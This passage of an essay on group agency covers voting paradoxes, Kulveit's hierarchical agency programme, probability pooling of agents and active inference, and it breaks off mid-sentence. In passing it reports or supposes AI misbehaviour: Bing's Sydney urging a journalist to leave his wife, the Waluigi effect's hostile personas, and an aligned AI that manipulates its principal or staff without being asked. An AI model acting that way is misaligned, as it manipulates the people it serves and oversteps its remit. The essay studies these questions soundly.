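Individualists reply that we can explain all this in terms of people and the rules they follow. Kirk Ludwig develops a view of this kind in *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017). Corporations seem to have goals of their own partly because employees come and go while the structure of roles remains. Ludwig analyses these roles as *status roles*. A status function, such as a banknote's function as money, exists because people collectively accept it. A person in a status role, such as a treasurer, performs the function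 partly by acting intentionally in that role. On a view like this, "the team decided to ship the patch" means that three people accepted a procedure and voted, and that a colleague whose job is to release patches acted on the result. This doesn't require the team to have a mind of its own that believes the patch is safe.

List and Pettit partly agree with this. *The Normative Standing of Group Agents* (2012) describes them as holding both that groups literally have attitudes, which we can't analyse as attitudes of their members, and that good explanations should not posit forces beyond what individuals think and do. The dispute is therefore about whether there is still a group belief left to describe once we have described the individuals and their rules.

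The theorem doesn't settle this. In *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012), the philosopher Kurt Sylvan argues that List and Pettit's central inference is invalid. They observe that groups must often believe things that few members believe, and that these beliefs depend on the members' attitudes to other propositions. They infer that facts about the group are not readily reducible to facts about individuals, or predictable from them. But the patch team's decision can always be predicted from facts about individuals, namely the six votes on the premises, together with the counting rule. The theorem rules out reducing the group's attitudes to its members' attitudes one proposition at a time, but it doesn't rule out a more complicated reduction.

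Sylvan seems to be right about cases like the patch, so support for group beliefs has to come mainly from List's argument from explanation. That argument is stronger for a large company than for three reviewers with a written rule. An outsider usually has no record of the company's internal votes, and its procedures may be informal or change from one decision to the next. Treating the company as wanting to enter a new market may be the only workable way to predict what it will do. An individualist can still reply that complete records would make talk of what the company wants unnecessary, as the full email log would for the consultancy's "strategy". The dispute then depends largely on whether an explanation that nobody could use is a real alternative to one that people can use. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's account with one based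 on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research into how people coordinate their intentions.

The question affects whom we can hold responsible when something goes wrong. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List argues that we can close such gaps in responsibility by holding the company itself responsible. Individuals remain answerable for carrying out its actions, authorising them or designing its structure, but their shares of responsibility need not add up to the whole.

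### Do language models face the dilemma?

The theorem should apply to language models as well as to people, since it requires only members who answer yes or no. Models sometimes contradict themselves, but List and Pettit's result still holds if a rule has to handle irrational members as well as rational ones.

An experimenter could easily give several models the patch, record each one's judgment on all three propositions, and change the counting rule. Searches up to December 2026 found no experiment that did this or otherwise had language models vote on logically connected propositions. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes systems that combine outputs by majority vote, sometimes giving more weight to confident models. If such a system counts votes only on the final answer, its results cannot show whether that answer conflicts with the majority's reasons.

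*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found that small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made better collective judgments when they deliberated than when the researchers only combined their separate answers. This doesn't show that discussion would prevent the dilemma, because models could all become more accurate and still disagree about the premises in the pattern that causes it.

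*Silent Dissent* (2026) studied agents that gave in to a unanimous majority. In three of the four models, the researchers could still find the premise behind an agent's original answer in its internal activity, though the agent no longer stated it. Artificially strengthening that premise brought the original answer back only in the Qwen models, so it is less clear that the premise still had much influence in the others. List and Pettit model judgments on acts of assent, which would make the agents' stated answers the ones to count. But a researcher who wants to predict what the group will do next may also need to know which premises its members still represent but no longer defend.

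## What should a theory of agents made of agents explain?

List and Pettit's work on voting explains how a company could hold a view that most of its employees reject, but it takes the employees' opinions as given. It doesn't cover what happens when the company tries to make its employees more loyal, with bonuses for long service, team retreats or warnings about life at its competitors. Meanwhile, the employees are changing the company, since they write its policies and carry them out.

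Jan Kulveit and his colleagues in Prague want a mathematical theory that covers both processes. They call the subject *hierarchical agency*. It concerns systems in which it is useful to treat both the whole and its parts as agents. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group outlined the project when it announced its work in 2022. Kulveit described it at greater length to Filan in May 2024, and that November his dialogue with Claude set out what the theory would need.

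### Alignment interfaces

The group starts from alignment interfaces, the boundaries between systems with different goals, and sees a separate alignment problem at each. A common research strategy is to work on aligning the first very powerful AI with its creators and assume that it will then handle the other problems well, including politics.

The group expects the problems to affect one another much more than this strategy allows for. For example, an AI system skilled at understanding and persuading people might do exactly what its developer wanted and still disrupt a country's politics. If our company bought such a system to make its staff more loyal, the developer and the company might both be satisfied, but the trouble would be between the company and its staff.

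Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about advanced AI, objected in a comment on the group's announcement that the interface between developers and a single AI matters far more than the others. He called it "hugely more difficult, hugely more lethal, and vastly qualitatively different". He thought nobody had a workable plan for it, and that learning how to make people cooperate inside a laboratory, or how to persuade governments, would not help anyone find one. He suspected that researchers were turning to the other interfaces because those problems looked easier.

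Kulveit replied that he and Yudkowsky expect AI to develop differently. As Kulveit reads him, Yudkowsky imagines a sharp boundary between systems too weak to help with alignment and systems that would kill everyone by default. Kulveit expects mostly gradual change, so developers with good oversight could notice trouble and slow down. He also expects even the most powerful AI to be weaker than the rest of the world combined. No single system could then settle politics for everyone, and people would have to keep a population of AI systems in check. By then, AI systems might be doing some of the alignment research and some of the negotiating between institutions, so the technical details of how they deliberate would matter politically.

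Some commenters didn't accept this reply. One pointed out that Kulveit was treating several assumptions as one. For instance, progress could be slow without ever producing a system both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to help. Another shared Yudkowsky's reaction and didn't think it depended on how gradual progress would be.

Yudkowsky may be right that the developers' problem is the hardest, but that doesn't mean solving it would be enough. His claim that the problems have almost nothing in common technically is a stronger objection to the programme, because the group hopes that one theory will help with many of them, and the best answer would be to produce such a theory.

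### When institutions stop needing people

Gradual change has its own dangers. Kulveit told Filan that if companies and states move their thinking to AI, as in the scenario mentioned earlier, he expects them to treat people less well by default, because they are nice now largely for practical reasons. For example, a company that wants loyal engineers has to offer them something in return. Once AI does the engineering, the company no longer needs their loyalty and may stop offering anything for it.

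Kulveit compared this with states that are rich in natural resources. He argued that in most Western democracies, the people are the country's most important resource. A government that gets its revenue from diamonds or oil needs its citizens less, so they have less bargaining power, and he expected it to serve them less well on average.

Filan replied that Norway has a lot of oil and seems fine, and that Australia is "like five people and 20 gigantic mines" but is still relatively democratic. Kulveit suggested that countries like these got decent institutions before they got rich from resources, and that the order might matter. He was claiming a tendency, and didn't think individual countries were strong evidence for or against the mechanism.

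That is a reasonable defence, although Kulveit offered the correlation as something he would expect, not as a measurement. If the order does matter, it would be wise to secure legal protections while companies and governments still need people. But Norway may be too reassuring an example, because its government gets money from oil and still needs people to run the ministries, sit in the courts and serve in the army. A government that had automated all of that work would depend on its citizens for much less.

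### Relations between a whole and its parts

Game theory is the mathematical study of how agents with their own goals act when the results depend on each other's actions. It gives exact meanings to words such as "cooperation", "threat" and "defection", and it works well for agents on the same level, such as two people, two companies or two countries. The group calls this *horizontal* game theory and wants a *vertical* counterpart for a whole and its parts.

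In the dialogue, Kulveit compares the present state of the subject with the study of conflict before the mathematician John von Neumann, the economist Thomas Schelling and others gave it a formal theory. People had written about conflict in books on military strategy, gambling, board games and ethics, and most of the writers probably didn't think mathematics could help. But someone who read all these books might have noticed the same gaps in each. Kulveit thinks that writing about companies, states, living bodies and minds now has a similar set of shared gaps.

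The word "hierarchy" can misleadingly suggest bosses and subordinates. One commenter asked whether the key question was simply whether the agents at the top were aligned. Kulveit answered that the top level, in his sense, need not be the most powerful. A university's Tea Appreciation Society is a superagent made up of its members, but it has only a little agency. Our company's chief executive has more power than anyone else in the company but is still only one of its parts.

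This answers the objection if "top" means whoever gives the orders, since a company with a kind chief executive can still mistreat its staff because of how its bonus scheme and sales targets interact. If "top" means the company as a whole, the commenter is right that its alignment matters a great deal, but then researchers need a way to describe the goals of the whole and how its parts produce them, which is what Kulveit is asking for.

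### What the theory has to describe

Kulveit's first requirement is that the theory use the same kind of mathematical object at every level, an agent with something like beliefs and goals. If an engineer is an agent in the theory, then so are her team, her company and any trade association it joins. Kulveit calls such a theory *scale-free*. It doesn't assume that the only real agents are at one level, such as that of individual people.

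Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher working on his own scale-free theory, prefers the word "coalitional" to "hierarchical". He points out that a theory in which three layers do three different jobs would be hierarchical but not scale-free. He thinks "coalitional" captures the repeating pattern better because coalitions usually consist of smaller coalitions, as a political alliance consists of parties and the parties consist of factions. But "coalition" also suggests that members chose to join and could leave, and neither is true of the cells in a body.

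Another commenter on the dialogue doubted that the same interactions could hold at every level. In physics, a large system can behave completely differently from its parts. The large patterns in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that follow simple rules, are hard to predict from the individual cells. This is a good reason not to expect a company to behave like the engineers who work there. But the requirement is about what kind of object something is, and objects of the same kind can behave very differently. Game theorists call both a person and a country a "player" without assuming that they would make the same moves.

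A theory also has to account for influence in both directions. The engineers shape the company through their work and advice, and the company shapes them through hiring, training and pay. Kulveit uses a cult to illustrate how badly the downward influence can go. Its members come to act a little like robots carrying out a strategy that benefits the cult, and they seem to have lost some of their own agency. Yet if someone asks them, they approve of what they are doing. Their preferences already match the cult's, so a theory that recorded only preferences would show no conflict.

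The same difficulty could arise at our company if one engineer became loyal because the work had improved, and another because the company had gradually persuaded her that she couldn't manage anywhere else. Both would say they want to stay. Kulveit would like the theory to tell such cases apart by whether the parts gain or lose power to act. He suggests that the members of a well-functioning family can do more because they belong to it, and that the family has some agency as well. Too much agency can also move from the whole to its parts, until the whole becomes weak or falls apart. How to measure this kind of power is still an open question.

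The theory must also allow a group and its members to hold different beliefs. A company's engineers may all know that half of them are looking for other jobs, while its reports, which managers have tidied while passing them up the hierarchy, describe a contented workforce. If the company then plans a five-year project around its current staff, the false belief in the reports predicts the company's behavior better than the engineers' true beliefs do.

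Finally, the theory needs to allow agents at one level to have goals about agents at another. Our company wants more loyal employees because loyalty helps it to do other things, and a country may want more patriotic citizens for the same reason. These goals can conflict. According to the group's announcement, a team and the company it belongs to may compete for the loyalty of the same people. For example, an engineer is a member of two superagents, her team and the company that contains it, and the team may want her to protect its budget while the company wants her to report waste.

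Goals about other levels can also appear unintentionally. The announcement considers a person with conflicting wants, represented as a system *H*. It has parts *p*ᵢ with different wants, a shared picture of the world, and a rule Σ, such as voting, that combines the wants. An alignment method *f* is supposed to turn *H* into an aligned AI, *A* = *f*(*H*). But "aligned with *H*" could mean several incompatible things when the parts disagree. Worse, an AI successfully aligned in one of these senses might find its task easier if *H* became more consistent, and so have a reason to push *H* in that direction. If *H* were our company, the AI might start trying to make the employees more loyal without being asked.

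### How the existing theories compare

Game theory can describe the company and an engineer bargaining over pay, each with beliefs and goals. But it treats them as separate players, although the engineer is part of the company. It can also describe groups, but Claude observes in the dialogue that it usually makes a coalition a different kind of object from a player. The group had acknowledged partial answers from economics and several other fields, and a commenter on the announcement noted that organisational economists already have plenty of game theory about firms and their employees, managers and contractors. Such models can help the company choose a bonus that keeps people from leaving. They are less helpful for explaining how the company came to want loyalty if they start with an employer whose goals are fixed.

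Social choice theory, which includes the voting problems in the previous section, covers the upward direction. If the employees voted on a loyalty scheme, the theory would show how different rules turn their preferences into a decision. Kulveit objects that the result is typically something like a contract rather than another agent. The theory also takes the voters' preferences as given, which makes it hard to express the company's wish that the voters were different.

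Filan suggested *Cartesian frames*, developed by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, which offer flexible ways to divide the world into an agent and its environment. Kulveit had hoped someone would build on them. He said that the frames in their existing form don't include goals, so nobody can use them to describe what a company wants.

Markets do better, because traders set the price and the price changes what the traders do. Filan mentioned two theories that use markets to model a single reasoner. In one, the reasoner is working out which mathematical statements are true, and the theory treats it as a market where simple subagents bet against one another. In the other, small agents bid for control of the system's next action based on the reward they expect, and receive whatever reward the action earns.

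Kulveit thinks the relation between markets and traders is well worth studying but allows too few kinds of interaction. If our company were a pure market, its departments could bid for the right to decide how to treat the staff, but they couldn't advise, flatter or train one another. A market behaves differently if its traders can make even a few deals outside it. Poorer or less capable parts may also lose every auction and drop out. Filan noted that the bidding theory avoids this by giving every agent some money, so an agent can eventually bid again even after a long run of bad luck.

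Kulveit is most hopeful about *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce its prediction errors. It can do this by changing a prediction or by acting to make the prediction come true, as when someone who expects to be holding a cup of tea reaches for the cup.

The theory looks promising on several of the requirements. It expresses nearly everything as one kind of object, roughly a belief. In the versions closest to neuroscience, influence also passes both up and down between levels. For example, our company might predict that its engineers will stay for ten years and pass that prediction down to managers as a staffing plan. If engineers resigned, managers would report the resignations back up as errors in the prediction. The levels could hold different beliefs, and a prediction about the engineers could also serve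 as a goal for them.

It is harder to say what makes a prediction a goal. If the company lowers its forecast of loyalty after every resignation, it is only forecasting and doesn't want loyalty. Active inference deals with this through *fixed priors*, beliefs that the system can't revise. When a person's body temperature falls, the brain can't revise its prediction to match, so the person puts on a jumper. Without fixed priors, Kulveit explained, the system would mostly try to make its surroundings more predictable. A company could do that by hiring people who were reliably disloyal. Evolution supplied the body's fixed priors, but a company would have to get its own from somewhere else, such as its founders or investors, and a complete theory would need to explain how.

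Kulveit doesn't claim to have such a theory. He called the search "a bit of a moonshot" and compared the mathematics of active inference to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when physicists were still unsure which formulations were equivalent. He is also unsure whether leading proponents of active inference, such as the neuroscientist Karl Friston, are trying to explain too much with it.

### Are the parts agents at all?

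Kulveit applies the same approach to individual minds. He told Filan that he wants to reduce the risks from advanced AI, but also to drink good tea and spend time with his partner. He said he can think of these desires as parts of himself. Some people let one part rule and suppress the rest. He would prefer an arrangement in which each part benefits from belonging to the whole, and he hopes that a good theory could define exactly what it means for a superagent to be *kind* to its subagents.

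Kulveit thinks that AI models face a similar problem when their instructions conflict. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, told a *New York Times* journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Kulveit doesn't dispute the common view that this was a plain failure of alignment, but he points out that Microsoft had told the model to be engaging, and that the journalist presumably wanted a good story and got one. If a model has many conflicting aims and no clear way to resolve them, almost anything it does will be aligned with one of them.

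A commenter on the dialogue thought it was a mistake to describe a mind as made of many agents. The idea is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists, the commenter wrote, and it isn't very useful. The commenter expected the first very capable AI systems to have separate components with different abilities and tendencies, but few that would behave much like agents. Filan also said he wasn't sure he accepted the model for people.

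Kulveit applies the same test of brief description to parts as to wholes, so the boundaries between parts can be fluid. Whether the parts of a mind pass the test remains an empirical question. Drawing boundaries is easy, as another researcher showed in a comment on the announcement. A neural network with three layers can be described as one agent or as three agents that pass messages, and it will train identically either way. The second description would be informative if each layer had learned to pursue a different goal, but the researcher expected real networks to be much less neatly divided.

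The objection is much weaker for companies. Their parts are people, whom almost everyone already treats as agents, and the doubt is about whether the company itself is an agent. A team of language models lies somewhere in between, because each member is a separate system with its own prompt and messages, but attributing beliefs and goals to it may or may not help predict what it does.

The same commenter worried that alignment researchers rely too much on mathematics, since people usually understand economies, nations and minds by combining several partial theories. Kulveit replied that developers may need exact definitions when they train AI. They could train a model to minimise a precise measure of the difference between two probability distributions, or tell it in ordinary language to become less surprised by what it reads and reward it when it seems to comply. The second method depends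 on what the model takes "surprised" to mean, and heavy training could push that meaning far from what people intended. Kulveit thinks the same could happen with a word like "honesty", and that developers avoid this problem mainly because this stage of training is fairly shallow. A formula would be more stable, but it would only help if it captured what people meant by fairness or kindness.

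## Can several agents be described mathematically as one?

Several researchers have worked out small pieces of the theory that Kulveit wants. One proposal combines agents by multiplying their probabilities. Another tests whether a single agent could have had a reason to make the choices that a group's members made. A third fits a model of one mind to the behaviour of many agents. These proposals can give different answers even for a very simple group, such as two colleagues who have lunch together.

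### Agents as probability distributions

Suppose Asha and Ben work in the same office. When Asha eats alone, she goes to the café on 90 per cent of days, the noodle bar on 9 per cent and the sandwich shop on 1 per cent. Ben also goes to the café on 90 per cent of days, but he goes to the sandwich shop on 9 per cent and the noodle bar on 1 per cent. If they start eating together, where will they go?

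*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) defines an agent as a list like Asha's, with a probability for every possible outcome. The definition draws on the idea from active inference that an agent expects the outcomes it wants and acts to bring them about. Asha's 90 per cent therefore describes both how often she goes to the café and how strongly she favours it.

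There are two standard ways to combine such lists. Let *P*ᵢ(*o*) be the probability that member *i* gives to outcome *o*, and let βᵢ be the member's weight in the group, where the weights add up to 1. The *linear pool* averages the probabilities:

*P*(*o*) = Σᵢ βᵢ *P*ᵢ(*o*)

This has the same effect as drawing lots each day to decide who chooses. The *logarithmic pool* multiplies them:

*P*(*o*) = (1/*Z*) Πᵢ *P*ᵢ(*o*)^βᵢ

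Here *Z* is the sum of the products over all outcomes, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. In a logarithmic pool, an outcome needs some support from every member to get a high probability. If one member with nonzero weight gives an outcome a probability of zero, the group does too.

With equal weights, the logarithmic pool takes the square root of the product of Asha's and Ben's probabilities. This gives 0.90 for the café and √(0.09 × 0.01) = 0.03 for each of the other places. These add up to 0.96, so dividing by 0.96 gives probabilities of 0.9375, 0.03125 and 0.03125. The pair therefore goes to the café more often than either would alone, because each gives a probability of only 0.01 to the other's second choice.

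To decide whether a member benefits, Lee and colleagues measure its welfare from an outcome as the logarithm of the probability that it gives to that outcome. A member gains from joining if its expected welfare is higher under the group's distribution than under its own:

Δᵢ = E_*P*[log *P*ᵢ] − E_*P*ᵢ[log *P*ᵢ] > 0

Asha's expected welfare is −0.358 nats when she eats alone, −0.318 under the logarithmic pool and −0.445 under the linear pool. A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms. Ben's figures are the same by symmetry.

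| | Café | Noodle bar | Sandwich shop | Each member's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha alone | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | |
| Ben alone | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.9375 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 | +0.040 |
| Linear pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.088 |

Lee and colleagues show that the gain equals *H*(*P*ᵢ) − *H*(*P*) − KL(*P*‖*P*ᵢ). *H* is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a distribution is, and KL measures how far the group's distribution is from the member's own. The logarithmic pool makes Asha's lunches more predictable, which adds 0.0805 nats to her gain, and moves them away from her habits, which subtracts 0.0408. The linear pool makes them less predictable and also moves them away from her habits. Both changes reduce her gain, so it is negative.

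### When every member can gain

With only two possible outcomes, two agents with different distributions can't form a logarithmic pool in which one gains without the other losing. Suppose the noodle bar closes, and Asha now goes to the café on 90 per cent of days and Ben on 70 per cent. The pooled figure always lies between theirs, and with equal weights it is about 82 per cent. Ben gains because he gets more of what he already favours, and Asha loses. If one of them preferred the café and the other the sandwich shop, both would lose.

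With three or more outcomes, all members of a group can gain, and Lee and colleagues prove that such groups exist for any number of members. In their construction, all members strongly favour the same default outcome, and each has a different minor alternative that the others almost never choose. Asha and Ben fit this pattern, with the café as their default. If a distribution comes from a group in which everyone gains, so does every distribution close enough to it.

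Under linear pooling, no group can make some members better off without making others worse off, however many outcomes there are. The average of different distributions is always less predictable than those distributions are on average, and its distance from the members' own distributions can only add to the loss. Lee and colleagues compare linear pooling to a random dictatorship, in which a member may suffer badly when someone with opposite tastes is in charge.

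Some agents can't form a group that benefits all of them. For example, three colleagues might each have a different favourite place and go there on 98 per cent of days. The group's probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of the three favourites has a probability of a third or less. The colleague who prefers that place is worse off in the group, and changing how much weight each colleague gets can only change which of them loses.

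Copying one agent and altering each copy slightly generally doesn't produce a group in which every member gains, either. Lee and colleagues show this for cases where the group's distribution stays fixed and the members are only slight variations on it. No agent gains by joining a group that ends up choosing completely at random.

### Groups within groups

A member of a group may itself be a group. In a logarithmic pool, if we replace Asha with several subagents whose pooled distribution matches hers, and divide her weight among them in the right proportions, the whole group's distribution stays the same. A company could therefore pool its departments, or pool all its employees directly, and get the same result.

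The gains, however, can depend on how an observer divides the group's members. Suppose Asha is an equal pool of two parts. One almost never wants sandwiches, with probabilities of about (0.908, 0.091, 0.001), and the other wants them more often, with (0.826, 0.083, 0.092). Together they produce exactly Asha's habits. She gains 0.040 nats by eating with Ben, but the part that avoids sandwiches loses about 0.069, because she and Ben go to the sandwich shop on about 3 per cent of days, while that part alone would go on only 0.1 per cent. Lee and colleagues prove that in any group where everyone gains, an observer can divide a member so that one of the parts loses, even though the group's behaviour is exactly the same.

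Lee and colleagues prove that an observer can divide an agent into any number of different subagents, provided the agent gives every outcome a probability above zero. The observer can even choose some of the subagents in advance and then calculate the others needed to reproduce the original agent. So we can't tell from the formula alone whether Asha really has a part that avoids sandwiches.

We can also compute a logarithmic pool for Asha and a stranger on another continent, even though they will never meet. The formula describes what a group would do if it combined its members' tendencies in this way, and only observation can show whether a real group does so.

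### How far the assumptions reach

The weakest assumption is that log probability measures welfare, because expecting something is not the same as wanting it. Lee and colleagues also consider agents whose wishes are separate from their expectations, and prove that all the members can then gain even with only two outcomes. In their construction, each agent is nearly certain of one outcome but wants the other. Two football fans might support opposing teams in a final, each convinced that their own team will lose. If they pool their beliefs equally, both end up with even odds and feel better. The impossibility result for two outcomes therefore depends on the assumption about welfare.

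The measure counts repetition as a gain, even for agents that do favour what they expect. One of the proofs shows that an agent gains whenever the group merely exaggerates the agent's tendencies. Asha would gain 0.252 nats by going to the café every day, which she could do without Ben, and that is more than six times what she gains by eating with him. If she goes to the noodle bar because she likes some variety, going there less often might make her worse off.

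Lee and colleagues chose log probability because developers train language models to give a high probability to the text in their training data. They also point out that the last step in most neural networks turns a score for each option into a probability, so adding the scores from different parts has the same effect as logarithmic pooling. This is a good reason to use the formula for parts of one network, but a weaker reason to call the result welfare. Training text comes from outside the model, whereas the group itself produces the outcomes in the pool, so a member scores well whenever the group does something the member considered likely.

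Lee and colleagues' main application is also inside one network. It concerns the *Waluigi effect*, named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games, in which training a chatbot to be helpful can make it easier to prompt into being hostile. They treat the chatbot as a pool of personas. Suppose a developer gives more weight to a benevolent persona, doesn't reduce the weight of any similar ones, and keeps the chatbot's overall behaviour nearly the same. An opposing persona must then gain weight to cancel out the extra benevolence. They also prove that, for a small enough change, bringing out the opposing persona and then suppressing it reduces bad behaviour more than reinforcing the good one alone. They call the analysis a theoretical baseline and don't claim to have found these personas in any particular model.

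Separate language-model agents combine their tendencies in messier ways than by multiplying probabilities. In the consultancy described earlier, the intern emails the director, who may change plans completely after reading the message. The theory covers only one moment at a time, so it can't describe this exchange, or how a group finds another way to reach the same goal after someone blocks its usual route.

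The pool and its members are all distributions, which meets the requirement in *Hierarchical Agency* that wholes and parts be the same kind of object. But the formula lets members influence the pool without letting the pool influence them. It can't represent, for example, that a year of lunches with Ben might give Asha a taste for sandwiches.

### Kosoy's test for collective intent

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a different kind of model in response to Kulveit's dialogue. Kosoy wasn't entirely convinced that hierarchical agency was an important way to frame the problem, but agreed that researchers should work out when they can treat a system of agents as a single agent. The answer might also settle a worry about aligning AI with people who have conflicting wants, if it shows that we can treat each person as one agent despite those conflicts.

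The model has a set *D* of possible decisions, a set *W* of possible worlds and a set *O* of outcomes. A known process *G* determines how likely each outcome is, given a decision and a world. Suppose an agent makes the decision *d*\*. We can ascribe a belief ζ and a utility function *u* to the agent if *d*\* is the only decision that maximises

E[*u*(*o*)], where *w* ∼ ζ(*d*) and *o* ∼ *G*(*d*, *w*)

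In words, *d*\* must be the single best choice for an agent with that belief and those preferences. This rules out complete indifference, which would make every decision equally good. The belief can depend on the decision, so an agent may think the world will be different if it chooses differently.

Kosoy applies the same test to a group as to an individual, treating the members' decisions together as one decision and the decisions of everyone outside the group as part of the world.

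In Kosoy's example, each of two players can choose heads, choose tails or toss a fair coin, and nothing else is uncertain. Both players toss. As individuals, they could be playing *matching pennies*, a game in which one player wins if the results match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the first player wants a match and believes that the opponent will somehow anticipate a fixed choice and do the opposite. Choosing heads or tails then loses for certain, while tossing wins half the time, so tossing is the only best choice. The second player can reason in the same way about avoiding a match, so both players have intent.

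The pair doesn't. Its two tosses make four results equally likely: HH, HT, TH and TT. A goal that explained this choice would have to give the double toss a higher expected utility than any other joint decision. But

¼[*u*(HH) + *u*(HT) + *u*(TH) + *u*(TT)] ≤ max *u*

because an average can't be higher than the largest number in it. The pair could have got its favourite result for certain by choosing it directly. If both players had chosen heads, the pair would have passed, since it might have valued HH above everything else.

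A penalty kick in football is similar. The striker picks a side unpredictably to fool the goalkeeper, and the goalkeeper dives unpredictably to avoid being fooled. We can explain each player's behavior by what that player wants, but the two aren't jointly trying to achieve anything by being unpredictable.

The finding depends on there being no third player trying to guess the pair's results. If there were one, two coin tosses could be the pair's best way to keep those results secret, and the pair would then have collective intent.

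Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because we can always invent a goal afterwards that fits what a group did. If two strangers in different cities put on a red hat and a blue hat, we can say that the pair wanted exactly that combination. A stricter test could require one utility function to explain what the group does in many situations. Kosoy described the model as extremely simplistic and thought that a full theory would first need a better theory of single agents.

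### A generative model for the group

Active inference offers another way to describe a group as one agent. In this theory, an agent has a *generative model*, which represents how hidden states of the world produce the agent's observations. It tries to keep a quantity called *variational free energy* low:

*F* = KL[*q*(*s*)‖*p*(*s*|*o*)] − ln *p*(*o*)

Here *q*(*s*) is the agent's current guess about the hidden state *s*. The first term measures how far this guess is from what the agent should conclude after observing *o*, and the second measures how surprising the observation is. The agent can reduce the first term by improving its guess and the second by acting to avoid surprising observations, so its fixed priors work as preferences.

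To be an agent of this kind, a group needs a boundary called a *Markov blanket*. It consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, knowing what is happening inside tells us nothing more about what is happening outside, and vice versa. For the consultancy, the blanket might consist of the client's requests, the intern's search results and the finished proposals. If the cost specialist also phoned the bank privately, the blanket would have to include those calls.

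We can't determine a group's generative model from its boundary alone. Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025), in *As One and Many*, estimate the model from the group's behaviour, much as psychologists estimate the parameters of a person's decision-making from their choices. They give three conditions for this. Researchers must be able to identify the group's observations and actions clearly at every step. They must be able to propose a suitable type of generative model for the group's environment. And different models must lead to noticeably different behaviour, so that researchers can use the data to distinguish between them.

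Waade and colleagues tried this on a simulated group that played a gambling machine with three arms. One arm gave the preferred result 80 per cent of the time, and the other two each gave it 20 per cent. One agent passed each result to 4, 8, 16 or 100 internal agents, which voted on the next arm. Another agent then chose each arm with a probability equal to that arm's share of the votes. The researchers fitted a single-agent model to the group's choices and estimated its *action precision*, α. The higher an agent's α, the less randomly it chooses and the more often it takes the action it considers best. They first tested the method on simulated behaviour with a known α, and it worked well for values between 0 and 1. Above 1, the behaviour was too regular for them to tell one value from another.

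When the voters were identical, the group had the same α as each of them. When α differed between voters, the group's α rose with their average, but less than proportionally. Changing the counting rule had a larger effect. If the group always took the option with the most votes, its α was much higher than its members' average, and the difference grew with the number of voters. Condorcet's jury works the same way, with many unreliable votes adding up to a reliable majority. When the voters had conflicting preferences, the group's α was much lower because their votes partly cancelled out.

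So the group can be more or less decisive than its members. An individualist could correctly reply that in this case we can calculate this from the members and the counting rule, as with the reviewers of the software patch. But the method doesn't require the researcher to know anything about the members, which would be useful for a group whose internal workings are hidden.

The experiment tested the method rather than whether groups are agents. Waade and colleagues set up the blanket by hand. The voters already knew the odds, so they had nothing to learn from the results, and they never talked to one another. The fitted model also had the group's preference built in, so the researchers estimated how reliably the group pursued a goal, not what the goal was. This matters most for the divided group. As Waade and colleagues note, an agent with no preferences behaves just like one with a very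 low α, so we can't tell from a group's choices whether it is careless or has no preferences. The researchers also didn't compare the single-agent model with any other model, such as one that tracked each voter.

Heins, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Spin glass systems as collective active inference*, had already derived a mathematical link between the two levels for a special case. A spin glass is a physics model of many tiny magnets in which some pairs tend to line up and others tend to point in opposite directions. Heins and colleagues designed active-inference agents whose collective behaviour was equivalent to sampling from a spin glass, and showed that the collective could be understood as performing a form of statistical inference. Waade and colleagues regard this as the main exception to the lack of earlier work on group-level models, but note that it applies to a fairly specific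 setting and doesn't connect the group directly to an environment.

According to the theory behind active inference, any system with a stable Markov blanket can be described as minimising free energy. If so, every group with such a boundary can be described as a single agent, but that description may predict the group's behaviour no better than a description of its members does.

### What an observer would see

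Suppose that over a year, Asha and Ben go to the café on 94 per cent of days and to each of the other places on 3 per cent. Three accounts interpret this habit differently because they treat randomness differently. On Lee and colleagues' account, these percentages are the pair's preferences. For Waade and colleagues, the pair could be an agent that prefers the café and sometimes chooses carelessly. Under Kosoy's test, the mixture would not express a collective goal if the pair could have gone to the café every day, unless they were trying to be hard to predict.

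An observer who knew how Asha and Ben behave separately could tell the two pools apart, because the logarithmic pool predicts the café on about 94 per cent of days and the linear pool on 90. It would probably take several hundred lunches to be sure. But no number of lunches would show whether every part of Asha gains, because different ways of dividing her into parts lead to the same lunches.

The observer could learn more by changing what the members want and checking whether a single-agent model predicts what the group does next. Jørgensen and colleagues did this in a simulation of countries that vote on pollution, comparing a model of each country as one agent with a baseline that predicted no change. The single-agent model reduced the error by 95 per cent under a voting rule that charges people for the effect of their votes on others, and by 89 per cent when the median vote won. Under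 random dictatorship, where a randomly chosen citizen decides, its error was 9 per cent larger than the baseline's. Linear pooling is also a random dictatorship, so a group that works this way may be hard to predict as a single agent as well as bad for its members. The model may have failed partly because random choices are hard for any model to predict.

The observer could wait for the café to close for repairs. If Asha and Ben then choose between the other two places in the old proportions, the observer would learn little, because both pools predict that even split. If they walk across town to another café, the observer has better evidence that the pair wants something.

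## How can data show that a group is more than a collection of individuals?

An outside observer may have only a record of what each member of a group did and when. The models in the previous section add an assumption about how the members combine, while another approach, based on information theory, starts from the record. Researchers measure how well the members' behaviour predicts what the group does next, and how much of that prediction depends on looking at several members at once.

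### Information that no single part carries

A staircase light often has two switches, one at the top and one at the bottom. The light is on when the switches are in different positions and off when they are in the same position, a relation that engineers call *exclusive-or*. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, someone who sees only the bottom switch has an even chance of guessing whether the light is on, and needs to see both switches to know.

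*Mutual information* expresses this as a number. It measures how much our uncertainty about *Y* falls once we know *X*:

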